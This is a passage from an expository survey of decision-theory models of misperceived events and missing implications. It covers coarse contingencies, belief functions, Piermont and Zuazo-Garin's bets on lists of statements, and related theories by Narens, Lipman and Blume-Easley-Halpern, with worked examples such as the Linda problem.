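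Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, set out the mathematics that Mukerji shares with Paolo Ghirardato. The person has probabilities for a list of rough situations. Each rough situation ω is compatible with a set of precise outcomes, Γ(ω), and she can't see further into it. Her belief in an event A is

ν(A) = μ({ω : Γ(ω) lies inside A}),

so she counts a situation towards A only if it guarantees A.

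Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, describe someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. She thinks only about whether it will rain, but a revolution in Haiti is also possible. Neither rain nor dry weather guarantees a revolution or rules one out, so her belief in a revolution is zero, and so is her belief in its absence. Her belief that there either will or won't be a revolution is 100%. This is the most extreme form of superadditivity, and it resembles Piermont's mirror image. If she read events broadly, she would give 100% to a revolution and 100% to its absence.

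Mukerji's formula and its broad counterpart are the belief and plausibility measures in Glenn Shafer's theory. Piermont's values have the same structure. If Γ(ω) is the set of outcomes that the person would mistake for ω, she counts ω towards H whenever Γ(ω) contains anything in H, which is how plausibility works. The objections to Shafer's theory as an explanation of the early experiments therefore apply here too.

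Ghirardato's rule covers both measures and everything between them. If an action could have several results in a rough situation, the person values it at

α × (value of the worst result) + (1 − α) × (value of the best result),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures her pessimism. In Dekel and colleagues' example, the investment loses 100 if there is a revolution and earns 10 otherwise. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and saving is worth 0 or 8. With α = 1 the investment is worth −100, and with α = 0 it is worth 10, more than either alternative. If rain has a 50% chance, she invests only if α is below about 0.04.

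For simple bets, Piermont's main theory corresponds to α = 0 and his mirror image to α = 1. The midpoint, α = 1/2, removes the problem with opposites. Suppose that exactly one of three suspects is guilty. There is a 60% chance that the situation points to a single suspect (20% for each) and a 40% chance that it is compatible with all three.

| Reading | One suspect | One of the other two suspects | That suspect and the opposite | All three suspects |
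|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (α = 0) | 60% | 80% | 140% | 180% |
| Midpoint (α = 0.5) | 40% | 60% | 100% | 120% |
| Narrow (α = 1) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

At the midpoint, the values for a suspect and the opposite event total 100% while those for the three suspects total 120%, which is the pattern in most experiments. The noise model predicts exactly these values with d = 0.2. A person who gives half credit to every outcome she can't classify will therefore make the same average judgements as someone who misreads her memories. This version still gives one event the same value under any description, and it can't produce the conjunction fallacy.

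Dekel and colleagues criticise Ghirardato for taking the person's view of each action as given, when a theory of this kind should derive it. If nobody can identify that view from her choices, the theory may have no testable implications. Epstein and colleagues make a similar complaint about Ghirardato and Mukerji. They instead infer the blurred view from how people choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will pick later. Piermont answers the criticism more directly, by inferring the map from the prices of simple bets.

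Piermont's subject is also narrower than that of Dekel and colleagues, who are interested in possibilities that a person doesn't think of at all. They observe that an empty remark, such as that an event might or might not happen, can change the decision of someone who had not thought of the event. In Piermont's theory such a remark should change nothing, because the event was already on the person's list of outcomes and she has only confused it with another one.

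### Other non-classical views of events

Piermont's conditions are the ones the mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski used to define the closure of a set, which adds to a set all the points arbitrarily close to it. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, use closure to describe a coarse perception that can't tell a set from its enlarged version. In their opening example, which has four elements, a, b, c and d, the sets containing only a, only c, and both a and c count as the same. This is the repaired Monty Hall map, with a and c as the two outcomes that the player merges.

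They replace the "or" condition with a weaker one, that a larger set never has a smaller closure. This lets them describe perception by shared labels. Another of their examples has four elements: a black female dog, a black male dog, a white female cat and a black car. The closure of a set contains everything that has all the labels its members share. The black male dog and the white female cat each have a closure of one element, but they share no label, so the closure of the pair is all four elements.

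Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique don't apply this to probability, but if the four elements are equally likely, a person who perceives them this way gives the dog and the cat a probability of 25% each and "the dog or the cat" 100%. Her judgements are superadditive even though she reads events too broadly. Without the "or" condition, a broad reading can therefore make judgements either subadditive or superadditive, and Piermont would not need a separate mirror image. But the overlap formula would no longer hold, so the amount by which the parts exceed the whole would no longer measure double counting.

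Narens also changed the structure of events. In Piermont's main theory an event and its opposite overlap, whereas in Narens's foundation for support theory some cases can belong to neither. In his account, a description brings to mind a set of clear instances. A person asked about homicide recalls some homicides and some other deaths, and judges the probability by comparing the support from each. Deaths that she doesn't recall, but would recognise as homicides if someone mentioned them, belong to neither set. Narens takes the rules for such opposites from intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" isn't always true.

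This can fit the homicide data, as an example with imagined numbers shows. Suppose support is just a count of instances. If "homicide" brings to mind 2 homicides and 8 other deaths, the answer is 20%. If the list with "acquaintance" and "stranger" brings to mind 3 homicides and 9 other deaths, the answer is 25%. If a question about either kind alone brings to mind 3 homicides and 17 other deaths, each answer is 15%, for a total of 30%. These are the medians that Piermont's theory can't reproduce. They fit easily here because the wording determines what people recall, but counts that nobody observes could fit many other results.

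In *A theory of belief*, Narens (2003) had instead kept ordinary events and added a second quantity, "definiteness". A person's belief in an event is its probability multiplied by its definiteness, which is lower when she knows little about the nature of the uncertainty. If she knows that two tennis players are evenly matched, she may give each a belief of 50%. For two players she has never heard of, she may also think that neither is more likely to win, but with a definiteness of 0.8 her belief in each is only 40%. Beliefs add up correctly among events of equal definiteness. But if two exclusive parts each have a probability of 25% and a definiteness of 0.9, and the whole has a probability of 50% and a definiteness of 0.8, her beliefs in the parts total 45% while her belief in the whole is only 40%.

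Narens writes that logical implication plays no role in his account of recall, whereas Piermont's theory defines the error entirely in terms of it. Narens's account also lets people miss implications that hold, such as the one from "Brazil" to "South American country". Piermont's theory rules this out because every reading starts from the true event. To allow it, a theory of implications has to start from the statements people read.

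## Misread statements and missing implications (2020 to 2026)

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, start from statements in ordinary language, such as "it is raining". Their theory treats two wordings of one event as separate statements, which a person may read differently. She may also fail to see that one statement implies another. In the later theory by Piermont alone, people see every true implication and some false ones. The joint paper, last revised in January 2026, allows people both to miss true implications and to see false ones.

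### Bets on lists of statements

A bet in this theory consists of a prize and a list of statements, and it pays if at least one of the statements is true. A person perceives that A implies B if she sees no gain in adding A to any list that contains B. With B on the list, she already wins whenever B is true, so if she thinks B is true whenever A is, adding A gives her no new way to win.

The definition covers every list because a single comparison can mislead. Suppose a man rounds his prices to the nearest 10 cents. He thinks rain is 60% likely and an earthquake on a dry day 2% likely, so he prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents whether or not it also pays out for an earthquake. But if a longer list already has a 64% chance of winning, adding the earthquake raises the chance to 66% and his price from 60 to 70 cents. The longer list shows that he never thought earthquakes imply rain.

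The main result is that the possibilities a person has in mind can be inferred from her bets if her preferences between bets are transitive. This means that if she likes one bet at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third. Some set of possibilities, with a record of which statements she takes to be true in each, then reproduces exactly the implications she sees.

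The statements "Linda is a bank teller", "Linda is active in the feminist movement" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" can form seven lists. If adding a statement to a list always makes a ticket on that list more valuable to a woman, she sees no implications among the three. The smallest set of possibilities that fits her bets has three members, each making one statement true. The largest has eight, including odd ones in which a list wins although nothing on it is true. We cannot tell from her bets whether she has these extra possibilities in mind. If we assume that a list wins only when one of its statements is true, the only possibility that can be added to the smallest set is that none of the three statements is true.

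The result assumes little about the person, so it also predicts little, since almost any choices without cycles fit some set of possibilities. The method is also laborious, because ten statements make 1,023 lists.

### Understanding "and", "or" and "not"

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin add conditions for sound reasoning, which make the theory easier to refute. Each condition concerns a separate skill, and a person can satisfy some and fail others.

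| Skill | What her bets must show |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | If two statements mean the same, she perceives that each implies the other |
| Implication | If A really implies B, she perceives that it does |
| "And" | Something implies "A and B" exactly when it implies A and also implies B |
| "Or" | "A or B" implies something exactly when A implies it and B implies it |
| "Not" | A and "not A" cannot both hold, and one of them must |

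The tests for "or" and "not" also require a rich enough set of statements. If a reasoner thinks that A does not imply B, some statement or list must describe A happening without B. With the three Linda statements alone, even a perfect reasoner fails this requirement, because she knows that some bank tellers are not feminists but has no ticket on "a bank teller who is not a feminist".

Piermont's later theory assumes the first two skills, so it cannot give a list and a general description different values. If readers lack these skills, the homicide medians for killings by an acquaintance or a stranger are easy to reproduce. A reader can take "homicide" too narrowly, leaving out 5 points that the list includes, and count another 5 points under both kinds of killing. The day and night version, where the list was judged no more likely than the general description, is still as hard to explain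 as before if the reader understands "or".

### Two readings of the Linda problem

Someone who prefers a bet on "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" to a bet on "bank teller" alone has missed that being a feminist bank teller implies being a bank teller. They must have in mind a possibility in which Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe two ways this could happen.

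She may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Ordinary conversation encourages such readings. If somebody introduces two friends and says one is from Australia, listeners assume the other is not. Or she may take "and" to mean "either", as in "he invited friends and colleagues to the party", where nobody has to be both. A second bet distinguishes the two readings.

| Change to the ticket | Correct reading | "Bank teller" excludes feminists | "And" means "either" |
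|---|---|---|---|
| Add "feminist bank teller" to "bank teller" | Worth nothing | Worth something | Worth something |
| Add "bank teller" to "feminist bank teller" | Worth something | Worth something | Worth nothing |

Neither reading alone can explain the 1984 averages that Busemeyer and colleagues quote, though a mixture of people with different readings could produce them. If each single description excluded the other, the three statements would be exclusive and could not total more than 100%, but the averages total 145%. If "and" meant "either", the conjunction would have to be at least as likely as "feminist", but its average was 47 points lower.

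Tentori and Crupi (2011) dispute Hertwig, Benz and Krauss's argument that the several meanings of "and" excuse the fallacy. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) tried to remove the ambiguity by using bets and statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and the fallacy was as frequent with bets as with ordinary probability questions. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, describes a version of the Linda problem in which 60 people chose which statement they would rather bet $10 on. The error rate fell only to 56%.

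These are among the closest existing tests, and they show that people still commit the fallacy when they bet. They don't identify which reading of the statements produces it, because that requires bets on lists. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* proposes such bets but reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published one that uses them.

People sometimes average the two prices, which complicates such an experiment. Someone who values "feminist bank teller" at 36 cents and "bank teller" at 26 may offer 31 cents for a ticket that pays if either is true. By the definition, she doesn't think that "bank teller" implies "feminist bank teller", because adding "bank teller" changed the price. But the price went down, which no reading of the two statements explains. An experimenter therefore has to record whether each price rose or fell, not only whether it changed.

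### Natural causes: parts too broad or whole too narrow

The same method applies to the deaths example, in which the judged probability of "natural causes" was 58% and those of its three parts totalled 73%. Suppose one person gave all four answers. She might have read the parts too broadly, counting deaths from several illnesses at once (say 7.5% of all deaths) under every part. Or she might have read the parts correctly but the whole too narrowly, thinking of a peaceful death in old age and leaving out 10 points of cancer deaths and 5 points of heart attacks. Her prices, in cents for a $1 ticket, would be as follows.

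| Statements on the ticket | Parts read too broadly | Whole read too narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 18 | 18 |
| Heart attack | 22 | 22 |
| Other natural causes | 33 | 33 |
| Natural causes | 58 | 58 |
| Natural causes, cancer | 58 | 68 |
| Natural causes, heart attack | 58 | 63 |
| Cancer, several illnesses at once | 18 | 25.5 |
| Cancer, heart attack, other natural causes | 58 | 73 |

The first four prices are the same under both readings, so the original questions cannot show which reading a person has. Adding "cancer" to "natural causes" can, because the addition is worth nothing to the broad reader but 10 cents to the narrow reader, who has missed that a death from cancer is a death from natural causes.

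A perfect reasoner would also refuse to pay for the addition, so that bet can reveal a missing implication but not a false one. The seventh row reveals a false one. The broad reader thinks a death from several illnesses is a cancer death, so she pays nothing extra to add it to "cancer", although it belongs under "other natural causes" in this example's records.

The narrow reader resembles the people described by support theory, who find less evidence for a general description than for a list of its cases, while the broad reader resembles Piermont's traveller, who counted one outcome under two events. The same person may make both errors, and the homicide medians suggest that their relative size depends on the example.

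A practical objection is that people may learn something from reading the ticket. Someone who overlooked cancer when she judged "natural causes" alone may notice that cancer is a natural cause when she sees the two printed together, and so offer nothing extra for the addition. She would then appear to have counted cancer from the start. Ahn and Ergin's insurance customer, who sees that two policies are equivalent once she compares them side by side, poses the same problem for their theory. Rewording the ticket does not avoid the problem, because the test needs both statements on one list.

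### Ruling out possibilities and realising implications

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin distinguish two kinds of learning. A person can learn an event, which rules out some possibilities without changing how she reads the others. She can also realise an implication. In the Linda problem, a participant who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists may realise that a feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. She rules out no possibilities, but now counts "bank teller" as true in one where she had counted it as false.

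A person never loses any of the five skills by ruling out possibilities. If B holds in every possibility where A holds, removing possibilities cannot create one where A holds and B doesn't. The same reasoning applies to "and", "or" and "not". Her reasoning may improve, because a reading that is wrong in some possibilities can be right in all those that remain.

Their example is a version of Esponda and Vespa's voting game in which the two colours are equally likely and the player gets a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The player knows that the computers disagree only if the true colour is blue, but treats "my vote decides the outcome" as unrelated to the colour. After a red signal, she thinks that "red, and my vote decides" is twice as likely as "blue, and my vote decides", so she votes red. If she first sees the computers disagree, only blue possibilities remain, so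 she votes blue without having to understand why her vote matters.

She may also realise at that point that a disagreement makes her vote decisive. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suggest testing this by checking that, after seeing the votes, she won't pay to add "my vote decides" to a ticket on "blue". But once every remaining possibility is blue, no addition can improve that ticket, whether or not she has realised that her vote decides. A ticket on "my vote decides" alone would be a better test, because only someone who has realised this should pay the full value of the prize for it.

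The original experiment is less favourable to this account. Most of Esponda and Vespa's participants could state the implication that the player in the example misses, but few of those who had been voting wrongly then acted on it. Under a theory that measures understanding by bets, participants who stated the implication but did not act on it might count as never having understood it.

The theory also bears on why certainty helps. In Martínez-Marquina and colleagues' experiment, finding out the value of a single company counts as learning an event, but people who priced two companies of known value could rule nothing out, since both values still mattered. Under the theory, their advantage over people who priced one company of uncertain value must come from a description that made the right implications easier to see.

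Keeping the five skills does not guarantee better judgements. The Monty Hall player who merges two outcomes still has all five after she learns which door the host has opened, but her probability for her own door rises from the correct 1/3 to 1/2.

A person can lose one of the skills by realising an implication. Suppose someone reads the death records correctly, so that "cancer and heart attack" is impossible for her because each death has one recorded cause. She then comes to believe that a death from several illnesses is a cancer death, and also that it is a heart-attack death. The theory assumes that people never lose an implication, so "cancer and heart attack" stays impossible for her. She now thinks that "several illnesses" implies "cancer" and implies "heart attack" but does not imply their conjunction, so she fails the condition for "and". She is now also the broad reader in the table.

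Under the theory, she can't correct her mistake, because both kinds of learning preserve every implication a person already sees, including the false ones. In reality, a records clerk could correct her in a sentence. The theory therefore describes how people recover from missing implications, but not from conflating events.

### When a description has two meanings

A missing implication can also make a worse option look acceptable. Suppose one contract pays $4 if Linda is a bank teller and $2 if she is not. Another pays $3 if "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller" is true, and $1 if she is not a bank teller. Because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, the first contract pays $1 more in every case.

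A person who takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists sees a conflict in the second contract, which seems to pay both $3 and $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. Suppose this person thinks there is a 60% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller, a 5% chance that she is a non-feminist bank teller, and a 35% chance that she is neither. They value the first contract at $2.10 and the second at anything from $1.10 to $2.30, depending on which payment they think applies.

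Piermont and Zuazo-Garin assume that the decision-maker definitely prefers one option only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. She therefore can't rule out the second contract. The rule is close to Li's obvious dominance, which also compares worst results with best ones, but here the range of values comes from the wording.

They apply this to auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so her best bid is what the object is worth to her. A bidder who misses this may think that a lower bid could also lower the price she pays. If the object is worth $4 to her, she can't rule out bidding $3 or $5, so the theory allows overbidding but doesn't explain why people would bid too high instead of too low.

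### Other theories of choice over descriptions

Economists had earlier tried to model people who don't see all the consequences of what they know. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines a choice between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of two is 1, and otherwise holds $200. If the digit is not 1, then in standard theory the box is a certain $200, because the digit has the same value in every consistent possibility. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably take the $100.

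Lipman represents such a person by adding "impossible worlds", in which the digit is 1, to the possibilities she considers. He derives these worlds from her preferences after she receives different pieces of information, rather than choosing them in advance. One piece of information is at least as informative to her as another if adding the second to the first changes nothing.

Lipman's test mirrors the one with bets. Someone who knows that a death was due to cancer learns nothing from "it was due to natural causes", and someone who holds a ticket on natural causes gains nothing from adding cancer to it. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin say Lipman's theory is about equivalent statements rather than implications in general. This is slightly too narrow, since one of his examples concerns people who recognise every implication from one single statement to another.

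Lipman points out that his theory excludes a person who can take one step of reasoning but not two, and the theory based on bets shares this limitation. Suppose she sees that glioblastoma, a brain tumour, is a cancer and that cancer is a natural cause. Adding "cancer" to a ticket on "natural causes" then adds no value for her, and nor does adding "glioblastoma" to the longer ticket. Transitivity therefore forces her to see that glioblastoma is a natural cause. People with limited time may stop after the first step.

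Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe choices as small programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares, otherwise buy Google". The "if" parts are statements, and each person has her own theory of how they relate. One of their examples is a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil and colleagues. In that study, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when the figures gave the number of patients who survived, and 44% did when the figures gave the number who died. The two sets of figures were equivalent, but someone whose theory doesn't connect "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die" can give different answers and still maximise expected utility.

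Blume and colleagues relate this to support theory. A casual baseball fan may not know that "a weak defence" means "bad pitching or poor fielding", so she may assign different probabilities to the two descriptions. They propose measuring the framing effect as the total probability of the possibilities in which she counts one description as true and the other as false. In the deaths example, the effect between "natural causes" and the list of its parts is 15% for the narrow reader and zero for the broad reader.

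Their theory identifies less about the person than Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's does. The modeller partly chooses the possibilities, and when few programs are available, the person's choices may fit any probability above one half. Their theory also has two kinds of learning, which differ from the two above. A person can learn about the world, or learn more about her own preferences by settling a comparison she had left open. *Language-based Decisions* (2021), by Bjorndahl and Halpern, extends their approach by using statements to describe outcomes as well as the possibilities that lead to them.

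Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, suggest that someone might read a statement too broadly or too narrowly because her own language lacks the words for it. In their example, one person describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, worth $15. The first person can't express "500 to 700 yuan" exactly. The closest statement that covers it is "$70 to $110", and the closest that lies within it is "$80 to $100".

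The same two translations produce both kinds of non-additive judgement. Suppose the first person gives each $10 step between $60 and $90 a probability of 10%.

| Statement in yuan | Exact range | Covering translation | Translation that lies within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 500 | $60 to $75 | $60 to $80, 20% | $60 to $70, 10% |
| 500 to 600 | $75 to $90 | $70 to $90, 20% | $80 to $90, 10% |
| 400 to 600 | $60 to $90 | $60 to $90, 30% | $60 to $90, 30% |

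The covering translations of the two parts total 40%, compared with 30% for the whole, because both include the step from $70 to $80. The translations that lie within the parts omit that step and total 20%. In each case, the translation of the whole is exact and only the translations of the parts are wrong.

In all of these theories, the error lies in what people take a statement to mean. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews a different idea, that people care about the wording itself, so an outcome's value to them depends on how someone describes it. Lipman excludes such cases by limiting his theory to people who don't notice that two descriptions are equivalent. The betting definition excludes them too. If a person sees that A and B imply each other, a ticket on A and a ticket on B are each worth the same to her as a ticket on both. She must then pay the same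 for A as for B, however much she prefers the wording of one.
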